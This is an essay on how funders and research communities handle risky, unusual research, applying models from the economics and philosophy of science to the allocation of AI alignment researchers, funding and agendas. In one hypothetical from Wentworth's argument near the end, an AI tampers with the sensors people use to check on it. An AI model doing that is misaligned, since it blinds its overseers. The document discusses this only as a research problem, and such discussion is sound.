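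Gross and Bergstrom give a numerical example. The chance of publishing is e(1 − r), and published results have an average value of r, with many small results and a few large ones. Average output is therefore e × r × (1 − r), which is highest, at 0.25, when effort is 1 and risk is 0.5. Effort costs 0.1e², satisfaction is the square root of the reward, and the budget equals total output. Different ways of rewarding scientists then have these effects:

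| Reward | Risk taken | Average output | Scientist's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all who work hard (effort visible) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Equal to the value of the result | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Equal to the square of the value | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If every published paper earned the same reward, scientists would take no risk, because avoiding risk would give them the best chance of publishing. If the reward equals the value of each result, they take some risk, but too little. If the reward equals the square of that value, major discoveries earn far more than minor ones, which is enough to raise risk to 0.5. But scientists are then worse off, because so much of their income depends on luck.

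Scientists largely set their own rewards, since they decide whom to hire and whose work to honour. In this example, the rewards that suit them best produce an output of about 0.203, 19 percent below the maximum. They accept slower progress in return for more security. An outsider who cared only about progress could impose steeper rewards, but would have to ask the scientists which discoveries deserved them.

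The proof applies only when effort affects nothing but the chance of publishing. Gross and Bergstrom found the same pattern in a second example, where effort also improved the published results, but they could not prove that it always holds. They also assume that all scientists are alike and that each attempts one project, whereas real researchers can protect their careers by combining a risky project with safer ones.

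### Luck that students cannot inherit

Risky work could also disappear from a field without anyone deciding to avoid it. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) simulates a community of 100 laboratories, half of them conservative and half risky. In each round, a conservative lab has an 80 percent chance of success, and a success earns one unit of credit. Each risky lab has its own randomly drawn chance of success, usually low and sometimes zero, but a success earns between 2 and 20 units, depending on the simulation.

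After each round, the oldest lab in a random sample closes. The lab with the most credit in another random sample then trains a student, who founds a new lab of the same type. Over many rounds, one type tends to take over.

Risky labs can take over even when they earn less on average. In one set of simulations, a success was worth 10 units, and no risky lab had more than an 18 percent chance of one. Risky labs averaged about 0.5 units a round at the start, compared with 0.8 for conservative labs, yet the two types took over equally often. About three in ten risky labs could expect to earn more than 0.8, and those with the best odds could expect 1.8. These labs trained enough students to make up for the rest.

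In O'Connor's model, stronger competition helped the risky labs further, because when more labs competed to place each student, only the very best succeeded, and those were usually risky. Some philosophers of science think competition for jobs makes science more cautious, and it may still have that effect on individuals, who can respond by choosing safer projects. The model also leaves out the pressure on young scientists to publish quickly.

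Risky labs did worse when students could not repeat their teachers' success. O'Connor points out that a student of an economist who models household bargaining can build another such model, but a student of Einstein can't expect to match his discoveries. Einstein's student may learn to take risks but still needs a new idea, which has its own chance of working. In simulations where a success was worth 7 units, risky labs did well if students usually inherited their teacher's chance of success, and conservative labs dominated if students usually did not. A lucky lab still trained many students, but on average they were no luckier than other risk-takers. A large enough prize could overcome this disadvantage, as it did in the simulations with 10-unit prizes, where no student of a risky lab inherited the teacher's chance.

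O'Connor offers this only as a possible cause of caution in science. Still, it suggests that a risky agenda will last longer if it produces methods newcomers can learn. An agenda that depends on one person's insight may end with that person, even if it succeeds.

### How reviewers treat unusual work

The European Union created the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund "high risk/high gain" research. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) examined 10,036 applications from the ERC's first seven years to see whether it did. They could not read the proposals, so they looked at applicants' publications from the previous five years. About 14 percent of applicants had at least one paper among the most novel 1 percent in its field, by Wang and colleagues' measure of new journal pairs.

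Applicants with highly novel records succeeded about as often as others, but they were more likely to have highly cited papers, which the ERC's panels strongly favoured. After adjusting for citations, number of papers, field and country, the study found that a highly novel record reduced an applicant's chances. The estimate implies that such a record would lower a 10 percent chance, roughly the ERC's average, to about 7 percent. Novelty also reduced the chances of applicants with highly cited papers.

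The penalty was somewhat larger for early-career applicants. It reduced a 10 percent chance to 6.8 percent for them and to 7.3 percent for established scientists, a gap small enough to be random. The penalty was clearest for early-career applicants who had novel papers but no highly cited ones. The journal version of the study, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), adds that novelty counted against applicants more if they worked outside the top institutions.

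Winning a grant had no clear effect on how often established scientists published highly novel work. Early-career winners published such work more often than applicants who were rejected at the final stage, partly because the rejected applicants cut back on it. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the rejected applicants had learned that novelty is not rewarded.

Records alone cannot show whether reviewers had good reasons for rejecting these applicants. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied reviewers' judgement more directly with an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They had 142 researchers each review about 15 proposals on diseases of the hormone system, chosen at random from 150. The reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact, without knowing who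 had written it.

Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was most distant. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the difference must come from the match between reviewer and proposal. Boudreau and colleagues think experts give lower scores because they notice more flaws. Using only the closest experts' scores would have moved the average proposal more than 30 places in the ranking.

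Reviewers also gave lower scores to the most novel fifth of proposals, those with the most combinations of topics that had never appeared together in medical research. Among the other proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. This result is less certain than the one about expertise because nobody can assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may really have been worse. The estimate also uses only the 689 reviews with enough information about the applicant.

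Reviewers can treat risk and novelty differently. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) studied 103,164 funding periods of the NIH's standard research grant. It measured risk in four ways, including how extreme a project's results were and how far the scientist had moved from earlier work. On each measure, the riskiest tenth of grants won renewal 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth. But novel grants won renewal more often than others.

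Some penalty for risk may be sensible, because scientists can be overconfident about their ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the NIH's penalty is too large, partly because patents cited the renewed risky grants more often than the renewed safe ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, since projects held to a higher standard tend to look better on average even when that standard is appropriate.

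### Four possible remedies

Longer grants give researchers time to recover from a failure, which may encourage them to take risks, but it is hard to predict which researchers will respond. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked American professors what they would do with an imaginary grant of random size and length. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and the effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 percent changed the chance that a professor would choose a particular strategy by 1 or 2 percentage points. In contrast, the ERC's five-year grants affected risk-taking among early-career scientists but not established ones.

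In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the flawed proposals and the funder picks winners at random from the rest. Supporters argue that reviewers are bad at ranking good proposals. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that review scores predict later success weakly or not at all, although reviewers may be able to tell good proposals from flawed ones. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals pass the first check and there is money for ten. A strange proposal that reviewers would have ranked 30th then has a 25 percent chance of funding, the same as the one they would have ranked first.

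A funding lottery doesn't help an unusual proposal that reviewers reject at the first check, and it wastes what reviewers know about the best proposals. But it could justify shorter applications. According to Schweiger and colleagues, scientists spend 25 to 50 days on each proposal. With success rates between 10 and 25 percent, applicants work 100 to 500 days for each project funded.

A funder could also let one enthusiastic reviewer outweigh several doubters. The NIH ranks proposals mainly by their average score, which favours those that everyone quite likes. If 9 were the best score, a proposal that got 7 from all five reviewers would beat one that got 9, 9, 9, 4 and 3, which averages 6.8.

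Scientists would often choose differently. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) showed 313 biomedical researchers real project summaries with invented review scores and asked which they would fund. The researchers cared most about the average score, but they also valued disagreement among reviewers, accepting an average 0.1 points lower for each extra unit of variance. The disputed proposal in the example has a variance of about 7.4, so it would win easily. Researchers were most willing to back disputed projects close to their own field, and following the preferences of researchers close to a project's field would change the decision on about one project in ten.

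The experiment measured what scientists prefer, so it can't show whether disputed projects turn out better. Carson and colleagues also did not test the *golden ticket*, which some foundations give a reviewer to fund a proposal whatever the other reviewers think. Its supporters argue that a single bad review can get a proposal rejected, but the scientists in this experiment gave bad scores about as much weight as good ones.

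Removing outside reviewers does not guarantee bolder choices. Veugelers and colleagues describe a scheme at the US National Science Foundation that let staff fund high-risk projects on their own authority. The staff routinely used only a small part of the money available, even though some of the projects they funded had transformative results.

Funding people instead of projects lets researchers change direction without asking permission. The best evidence for this approach is still the record of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, though Myers and Tham note that its grants were also larger and longer. Someone still has to choose the people, and the ERC's panels also penalised novelty in the first round, where they relied heavily on applicants' records.

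### Telling an unlikely idea from a hopeless one

All four remedies could let in more bad ideas along with the unusual good ones, so a funder needs a way to reject hopeless projects without waiting years for results.

Reviewers seem better at finding flaws than at ranking good proposals, so a funder could ask them only to find flaws. They would have to name the step that fails and explain why. The funder could then reject a proposal because it contradicts a known theorem, but not because nobody in the field works that way. Experts in the proposal's own area suit this task because they notice more problems, and the funder can use their objections without relying on their scores.

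A team's record is a better guide to some risks than to others. Azoulay and Greenblatt give the example of scientists who tried to make insulin with genetically engineered bacteria in the late 1970s. The scientists had little doubt about the basic science, but the experiments were difficult and rivals might finish first. A team's record is good evidence about risks of that kind, but much weaker evidence about whether a new theory is true. ARC's bet that explaining a neural network is not much harder than training it depends mainly on a fact about neural networks, so even an excellent team could fail.

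Intermediate results can then help separate the remaining viable ideas from the hopeless ones. Suppose a funder has 100 strange proposals. Twenty have a 10 percent chance of success and the other 80 are hopeless, but the funder can't tell which are which, so the average chance is 2 percent. If 60 percent of the viable proposals and 10 percent of the hopeless ones pass an early test, 12 viable and 8 hopeless proposals remain, with an average chance of 6 percent. After a second, independent test of the same quality, about eight remain, with an average chance of 9 percent.

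The tests also eliminate almost two thirds of the ideas that might have worked. If passing is unrelated to which of those ideas eventually succeed, the expected number of successes falls from 2 to 0.72, but the funder pays to finish 8 projects instead of 100. Publishing a paper may be a poor test, because researchers can often publish interesting work on a theory that will never solve the problem.

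Some agendas offer no such test for many years. A funder then cannot easily learn whether a supposed 5 percent chance of success is really 0.05 percent, which is a good reason to start with a small grant.

Researchers also need a reason to report bad news. If a failed test ends their funding, they have the same incentive to choose safe projects as the scientists in Gross and Bergstrom's model. A funder can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to support a team's next idea if the team does the work well and reports the failure promptly.

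### When funders are few and know the subject

Alignment funders are often technical experts, and they may know their grantees well enough to see how hard they work. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, being able to observe effort removes the need to punish failure. A grantmaker who has read a team's notes and code can tell whether a failed project was a careful attempt or the team did little work. This advantage is smaller if the researchers will later need jobs from people who know only their publications.

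Expertise probably has mixed effects on which projects get funded. Boudreau and colleagues' experiment suggests that grantmakers will be hardest on proposals in their own speciality, but Carson and colleagues' study suggests that they may also be more willing than outsiders to fund a proposal that divides reviewers. Both studies involved biomedical researchers, so they are only a rough guide to alignment. The ERC's penalty for novel records may matter less where grantmakers can judge the ideas themselves, although many alignment researchers are early in their careers and have short records.

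The small number of funders is a bigger problem. Suppose each funder independently has a 70 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good but unusual proposal. With ten funders, the chance that all of them reject it is about 3 percent. With two, it is 49 percent, and higher if they consult the same advisers. An alignment researcher whom the largest funder turns down has few other places to apply, and so has a strong reason to propose something safer next time.

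## How many researchers an unlikely approach deserves

A group of researchers can do better if some of them work on an approach that the whole group considers less likely to succeed. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) gave the example of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs of it or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so each chemist sensibly chooses X-rays. The group never finds the structure, because only model-building would have worked and nobody tried it.

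Kitcher's real-life example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move a continent. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory anyway, and it later turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if the evidence at the time was against them. The number of people who should work on an unlikely theory depends on how many are already working on the leading one.

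### Dividing a field between two approaches

Suppose that at most one of two approaches, A and B, can solve a problem. A is the right one with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, which leaves a 30 percent chance that neither is. If an approach is right, n researchers working on it will solve the problem with probability

1 − e^(−n/50).

Fifty researchers would then have a 63 percent chance, 100 would have 86 percent and 200 would have 98 percent. This is one of the curves that Kitcher used, with numbers filled in. If a researchers work on A and b work on B, the overall chance of success is

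P = 0.6(1 − e^(−a/50)) + 0.1(1 − e^(−b/50)).

One more researcher on A raises P by about (0.6/50)e^(−a/50), and one more on B raises it by about (0.1/50)e^(−b/50). In the best division these two amounts are equal, since otherwise the field would gain by moving someone. Setting them equal gives

a − b = 50 × ln 6 ≈ 90.

The first 90 researchers should therefore all work on A. Beyond that, half of all newcomers should join B.

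| Researchers in the field | Best number on A | Best number on B | Success with everyone on A | Success with the best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| 200 | 145 | 55 | 58.9% | 63.4% |
| 300 | 195 | 105 | 59.9% | 67.6% |
| 1,000 | 545 | 455 | 60.0% | 70.0% |

A field of 100 researchers would lose almost nothing by ignoring B, but a field of 300 would lose 7.7 percentage points. B is equally promising in both cases, but the larger field has far more people than A can use. The 300th researcher on A adds only 0.003 points, while the first researcher on B adds about 0.2.

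The result depends on how quickly A runs out of useful work. If an approach needed 200 researchers instead of 50 to reach a 63 percent chance, nobody should work on B until the field had 358 people. The 50 in the formula is invented, so a large headcount alone, such as the one for iterative alignment, is not enough to conclude that an approach has run out of useful work.

The less likely an approach is to be right, the fewer researchers it deserves, and below some probability it deserves none. If B had a 1 percent chance of being right, it should get about 48 of 300 researchers, but they would raise the field's chance of success by only 0.4 percentage points. If B had a 0.1 percent chance, it should get nobody.

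B is also worth less if both approaches could work. If A and B are right or wrong independently of each other, B often succeeds when A has already solved the problem, so B should get no researchers until the field reaches 130 people. In a field of 300, B should get 85, and the best division raises the chance of success from 59.9 to 62.5 percent, about a third of the gain in the original example.

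If returns were logarithmic instead, B's share would stay the same as the field grew. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that in a field with many unrelated problems, total returns grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources, so each doubling adds the same amount. If A's returns on this curve were six times B's, the best division would be six researchers on A for every one on B. B would get 14 people out of 100 and 43 out of 300. This curve suits an agenda that can produce many separate useful results, while the original one suits an agenda with a single question to answer.

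### Approaches that need a critical mass

In both of these curves the first researcher on an approach adds the most. Kitcher also considered approaches on which a few people achieve very little until enough others join them. Suppose that A is like this, perhaps because its researchers first have to build shared tools. If A is right, let a researchers solve the problem with probability

3(a/150)² − 2(a/150)³,

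which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and reaches 100 percent at 150 people. B keeps its original curve.

A field of 100 now has a 44.4 percent chance of success if everyone works on A. Moving five people to B, which helped very slightly before, would cut that to 42.7 percent. Assigning everyone to A is best until the field has about 136 people. In a field of 300, the best split is about half on A and the rest on B, which gives a 69.5 percent chance of success.

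Increasing returns on A can even make B, the long shot, the better choice for a very small field. Ten researchers would have a 0.8 percent chance of success on A and a 1.8 percent chance on B. With 23 or more researchers, A is the better choice.

If B also needs a critical mass, scattered support is nearly useless. If B is right, five researchers would solve it 9.5 percent of the time with the original curve, but only 0.3 percent of the time with A's curve. A funder should then pay for a full team or leave B alone. Kitcher noticed that individual scientists have the same difficulty, since nobody gains by being the first to switch approaches. He suggested that laboratory heads can help because they can take a whole group with them.

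### Credit for being first

Researchers choose their own projects, and few do so by calculating what is best for the field. Kitcher thought ambition might still help spread them across approaches in a way that serves the field. Suppose everyone wants a prize for solving the problem, and each person on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. As more researchers join A, each one's chance of the prize falls, until B looks better to someone.

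In the original example, the field is too small for prize-seekers to switch to B. If all 300 researchers work on A, each has a 0.1995 percent chance of the prize. The first to switch would have a 0.1980 percent chance, so nobody switches and the field gets none of the benefit of working on both approaches. In a field of 600, prize-seekers would stop moving once 64 of them were on B, and the field would have a 67.2 percent chance of success. The best division would put 255 people on B and raise that chance to 69.9 percent, so the larger field would get most of the benefit from prize-seeking alone.

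Prize-seekers move to the unlikely approach too late because they care about their share of the prize rather than what they add. The 300th person on A adds almost nothing to the chance of a solution but still has as good a chance of the prize as anyone else on it.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) developed the idea that competition for credit spreads researchers across different approaches. Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens argues that this rule suits problems where a second success adds little, because it steers people away from approaches that already have plenty of researchers. Alignment might be such a problem, at least if one working method is enough.

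Strevens later examined how the rule can fail, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). If scientists share a bias towards one kind of research, their chance of credit falls as more of them crowd into it, which slows the crowding but does not undo it. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, add that credit often goes to the person most scientists hear about first. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found it independently about 30 years later and became known for it. Someone with few connections may therefore have less to gain from a neglected approach than these models assume, even if it works.

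### Why scientists crowd onto big problems

Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, modelled a different choice, in which scientists can join a race to solve a famous problem or carry on with their everyday research. Each scientist has some research capacity h, which includes skill, money and equipment. The expected gain from joining is

(V − xd) × h/H − F,

where V is the prize, d is the difficulty of the problem, x is the cost of neglecting other work, F is the cost of getting started, and H is the combined capacity of everyone in the race.

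In their example, V − xd is 15 and F is 4. Alice, a renowned scholar, has a capacity of 10. Her colleague Bob has 5, and Carol, who is early in her career, has 4. If Alice and Bob are in the race, Bob gains 15 × 5/15 − 4 = 1. Carol would lose about 0.8 by joining them, so she stays out. The model predicts that a big new problem will attract the scientists with the most capacity and that everyone else will continue their usual work.

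Too many or too few researchers may join an approach, depending on how the prize compares with the value of an earlier solution. Suppose one researcher would need 110 months on average to solve a problem. Ten equally good researchers working separately would need 11 months, and eleven would need 10. The eleventh saves one month but has a one in eleven chance of the prize, most of which comes at the expense of the other ten. Too many people will join if the prize is large and a month matters little, and too few will join if a month matters far more to society than to the researchers. Both can happen in alignment, since a fashionable agenda may offer good jobs for little extra progress, while an earlier solution to the whole problem could be worth more than any career reward.

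Publishing results early usually speeds up research, but Bergstrom and colleagues found that it can also drive researchers away. In another of their examples, two microbiologists race to solve a two-stage problem. If they can publish the first stage separately, the weaker one drops out after it, because a modest chance at the prize for the second stage does not justify starting it. The stronger one finishes alone, and the problem takes 2.44 units of time on average. If they can publish only the complete solution, both stay to the end and it takes 2.31. An agenda with easy early papers and a hard final step could lose researchers in the same way.

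### Giving up too early

A field can also abandon a good approach because everyone hears the same discouraging results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with simulated researchers who always use whichever of two methods they think is better. They learn from their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. Once everybody has dropped a method, nobody produces more evidence about it, so a run of bad luck can end its use for good. Zollman found that groups in which each researcher heard from only a few others took longer to agree but more often settled on the better method.

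That advantage is fragile. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. The two methods in Zollman's simulations worked 50 and 50.1 percent of the time, so they were very hard to tell apart. In groups of six, when the better method worked 51 percent of the time, limited communication raised the chance of choosing it by only about 2 percentage points. When the better method worked 53 percent of the time, the benefit disappeared. Larger groups and larger batches of data also reduced it. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that communicating less is poor advice for real scientists. They still agree with Zollman that *transient diversity*, which means keeping several approaches going for a while before settling on one, is beneficial.

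The standard historical example is also doubtful. Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, but for decades doctors blamed acid. The usual explanation is that a 1954 study by Eddy Palmer, which found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, persuaded everyone to stop looking. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature from the ten years before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely given up on bacteria. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong microbes, others could not repeat their results, and treatments that reduced acid seemed to work. The field still neglected the right idea, but probably not because of fast communication.

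Other simulations support transient diversity without restricting what people know. In *Better than best*, groups whose members switched to any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. But Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps scientists from agreeing too soon can also stop them from adopting a theory that works.

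Sharing every result and paying a second group to continue is safer for a funder than keeping people uninformed. If a promising approach fails an early test 40 percent of the time through bad luck, and everyone gives up after one failure, the field loses 40 percent of such approaches. If a second, independent group always tries again, it loses 16 percent. The extra test also costs money on hopeless approaches, so it makes most sense when testing is cheap and the approach differs from what everyone else is doing.

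### When experts agree

The worked example takes the 60 and 10 percent as given, but in practice people have to estimate them. If experts who started from different places all end up working on A, that is evidence for A. John Wentworth has made this argument about his own part of alignment. He said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had come from extremely different directions and were all working on basically the same problem of how abstractions arise and where human concepts come from. On this view, asking some of them to do something else for the sake of variety would waste what they had learned.

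Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. Suppose approaches A and B each start with a 35 percent chance of being right, and when one of them is right, an expert picks it 60 percent of the time. Five experts all pick A. If they judged independently, each pick multiplies the odds in A's favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so together they raise the odds from even to about 7.6 to 1. If the combined chance of A and B stays at 70 percent, A now has a 62 percent chance and B has 8 percent. But if four of the experts adopted the opinion of the fifth, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, which gives A 42 percent and B 28 percent.

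With the original curve and a field of 100 people, B should get nobody if the experts were independent and 40 people if they were not. An outsider who knew only that five experts agreed could not tell which allocation was right.

Agreement is probably often less independent than it looks, since researchers in a small field may have had the same teachers, read the same forum and applied to the same funder. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that as scientists grow closer to one another, they feel more certain of their findings while the findings become less likely to replicate. Career incentives can also produce agreement, since someone may work on A because it has jobs while privately thinking that B is just as promising. Where people work is therefore weaker evidence than what they believed before they knew their colleagues' views. Wentworth's example is stronger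 than most in this respect because the people he described started far apart.

Even independent agreement among experts does not mean everyone should work on the same approach. It raises the chance that A is right, but it does not create more useful work for the people already on A. If the five experts were independent and the field had 300 researchers, B would have only an 8 percent chance of being right, but the best division would still give it 99 researchers.

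## Where alignment researchers work, and why

Most people in technical AI safety work on current models. Probably only a few dozen work on theory meant to hold for a superintelligence. The popular agendas may have more people than they can use, or people may go where they can get something done.

### Counting the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work in technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. Its author listed 67 active organisations and judged the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published research, but describes each final number as an intuitive guess.

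The list's entries add up to 122 FTE in interpretability, 100 in evaluations of what models can do and how they behave, 82 in other work on the safety of language models, and 190 in a miscellaneous category that includes Google DeepMind. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their goals, has 8, and ARC has another 4 theorists. Together these two make up 2 percent of the total, compared with 20 percent for interpretability. The breakdown is crude because the list puts every organisation in a single category. For example, all 40 people listed for Anthropic count towards interpretability, although the company also has teams for oversight, control and character training.

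The total is probably too low. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought it left out dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work. Another noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept rising as new organisations came to light, and suggested that the true figure might be 50 to 100 percent higher, or about 900 to 1,200 FTE. The author replied that part of the rise came from a change of method. The new version assigns each organisation its present size for every year since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010.

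That shortcut makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. The fitted curve grows 21 percent a year, whereas a rise from 300 to 600 in three years is 26 percent a year. At 21 percent, technical safety would have about 730 FTE in 2026. That is roughly consistent with the June 2026 reply to *PSA*, which put direct alignment work at a few hundred people, because technical safety also includes evaluations and security.

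### Large and small agendas

Arb Research estimated the number of people on most of the agendas in its 2025 review. These are some of the largest and smallest:

| Agenda | What its researchers do | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by optimising their output | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find out how they fail | 100 or more |
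| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a model in use | 100 or more |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts | 50–100 |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be trying to cause harm | 5–50 |
| Heuristic explanations | Explain and predict a network's behaviour mathematically (ARC's agenda) | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Study which concepts different minds will share | 1–10 |
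| Scientist AI | Build a system that explains the world without pursuing goals | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents and of alignment between them | 3 |

The ranges are wide because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They warn that they mostly captured work that researchers can already write papers about, so they may have missed people with stranger ideas. The same person can appear under several agendas, so the rows do not add up to a total for the field.

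The two counts also differ in whom they include. Arb Research counts more than 500 people working on iterative alignment alone, including the teams that train the companies' products. The growth analysis covers people who work on safety full time and lists only 15 at OpenAI. Adding 500 product staff to the 604 people in the growth analysis would cut interpretability's share from 20 to about 11 percent. Theory is a very small part of the field in both counts.

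### What the money pays for

AI companies pay for most of the work on the largest agendas, such as iterative alignment and safeguards. Arb Research did not total the funding for each agenda, so it is less certain how money is divided among the agendas than how people are.

Philanthropic funding is growing and has recently moved towards more ambitious research. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the research training programme MATS, puts grants by Coefficient Giving's technical safety team at more than $150 million in 2025, which would be about two fifths of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed that year. Its 2026 grant to Resolution alone was worth up to $160 million and, according to Manifund, was the largest AI safety grant it had ever made. Resolution hopes for a breakthrough and has its own agent foundations team, so a headcount from 2025 may understate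 current support for such work.

Other funders support both popular and unusual work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main backers of Gleave's organisation, which had about 15 FTE in the growth analysis. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the money at 86 percent. That figure combines alignment with other work on AI, but the fund is also among the backers of several small agendas, including the learning-theoretic one.

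Individuals may find it harder than organisations to get money. The Long-Term Future Fund has traditionally given $5,000 to $200,000 to independent researchers and new projects. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that by April 2026 the fund was looking for new leadership, and warns applicants to expect delays. A training organisation founded in 2022 began making fast grants to individuals in 2026, which may fill some of the gap. An unproven idea usually starts with one or two people, so delays to small grants could harm neglected agendas more than similar delays to large grants.

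### What researchers thought in 2024

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the results of surveying about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 members of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good. AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research team, ran the surveys in 2024. It recruited almost everyone through posts on two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response.

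The researchers rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then predicted how the community as a whole would rate them. They generally disagreed that current research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, arrived. They also generally disagreed that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

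AE Studio took this as support for more work on neglected approaches, though it promotes such approaches itself and acknowledged its enthusiasm for them. People can doubt that a field is on track for other reasons. They may think that it has the right agendas but too few researchers, or that AI is advancing too fast for any agenda to finish. The answer about coverage bears more directly on whether neglected approaches deserve more work, but even if many approaches are untried, none of them may be good.

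The respondents were also most excited about evaluations and interpretability. Practical work on training came next, followed by plans to have AI solve alignment, and theory came last. AE Studio expected most neglected approaches to fall under theory. So the researchers wanted the field to explore more approaches but were least enthusiastic about the part with the fewest people. They predicted one another's preferences accurately, so it is unlikely that many were avoiding theory because they wrongly thought their colleagues disliked it.

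The sample was broad but not random, because people who never read the two forums had little chance of taking part. It included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18 percent of the researchers said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. About 60 percent had been in the field for less than two years, and most were under 30. The survey predates Resolution and the recent growth in funding, so it is better evidence of why the field took its present shape than of what researchers think now.

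### Searching under the streetlight

AE Studio suspected that researchers liked evaluations and interpretability because they could quickly make tangible, measurable and prestigious progress there. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, made a much harsher version of this argument in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compared the field to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his view, most safety researchers choose problems they can solve over problems that might decide whether humanity survives.

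Wentworth explains this with two imaginary graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place in a training programme. Alice works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its ordinary answers would mislead people. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck, but funders can easily see that he has made progress on something, and it is hard for anyone to measure whether that progress matters.

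This kind of selection can reshape a field quickly even if newcomers have no preference for easy problems. Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easier one. Each year, 20 percent of those on the hard problem and 80 percent of those on the easier one produce results, and everyone else leaves. After two years, 2 people remain on the hard problem and 32 on the easier one. The easier problem now has 94 percent of the remaining researchers, and that share doesn't depend on how important the problem is. Wentworth accepts this and says his model leaves open whether the easy problems are the right ones.

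He also thinks individuals avoid hard problems without noticing. A third character, Carol, realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Her usual method of trying something, looking at the result and improving it would then fail. She sees no way to begin, so she goes back to an easier problem. Afterwards she may say that the easier problem is a useful step, or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one.

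This second explanation is difficult to test. Wentworth expects anyone who avoids a hard problem to find another justification whenever one fails, so he can dismiss almost any reason a researcher gives. Someone who decided after careful thought that the simpler problem was a useful step would look just like Carol. The story of Alice and Bob is more persuasive because it does not require either of them to deceive themselves.

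Company leaders may add to the selection. In another of Wentworth's examples, the head of an AI company consults two safety thinkers. One believes alignment is incompatible with a race to build powerful AI, while the other's views could be stretched to permit one. The head adopts a version of the second thinker's views as the company's official position on safety and keeps racing.

### Reasons to choose tractable problems

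A later reviewer of Wentworth's post objected that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for solvable problems. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the keys are in the park and a 10 percent chance that they are under the light. An hour of searching in the right place finds them half the time under the light, but only 1 percent of the time in the dark park. The first hour therefore has a 5 percent chance of success under the light and a 0.9 percent chance in the park, so the man should start under the light.

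The man looking for his keys under the streetlight should move to the park after three hours, because each hour under the light adds less to his chance of finding them than the one before. Seen from the start, the second hour adds 2.5 percentage points, the third adds 1.25 and the fourth only 0.6. If the chance that the keys were under the light had been one in a thousand, he should have gone to the park immediately. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether work on current models has a real chance of helping with superintelligence. Wentworth thinks most of that work has almost no chance of helping.

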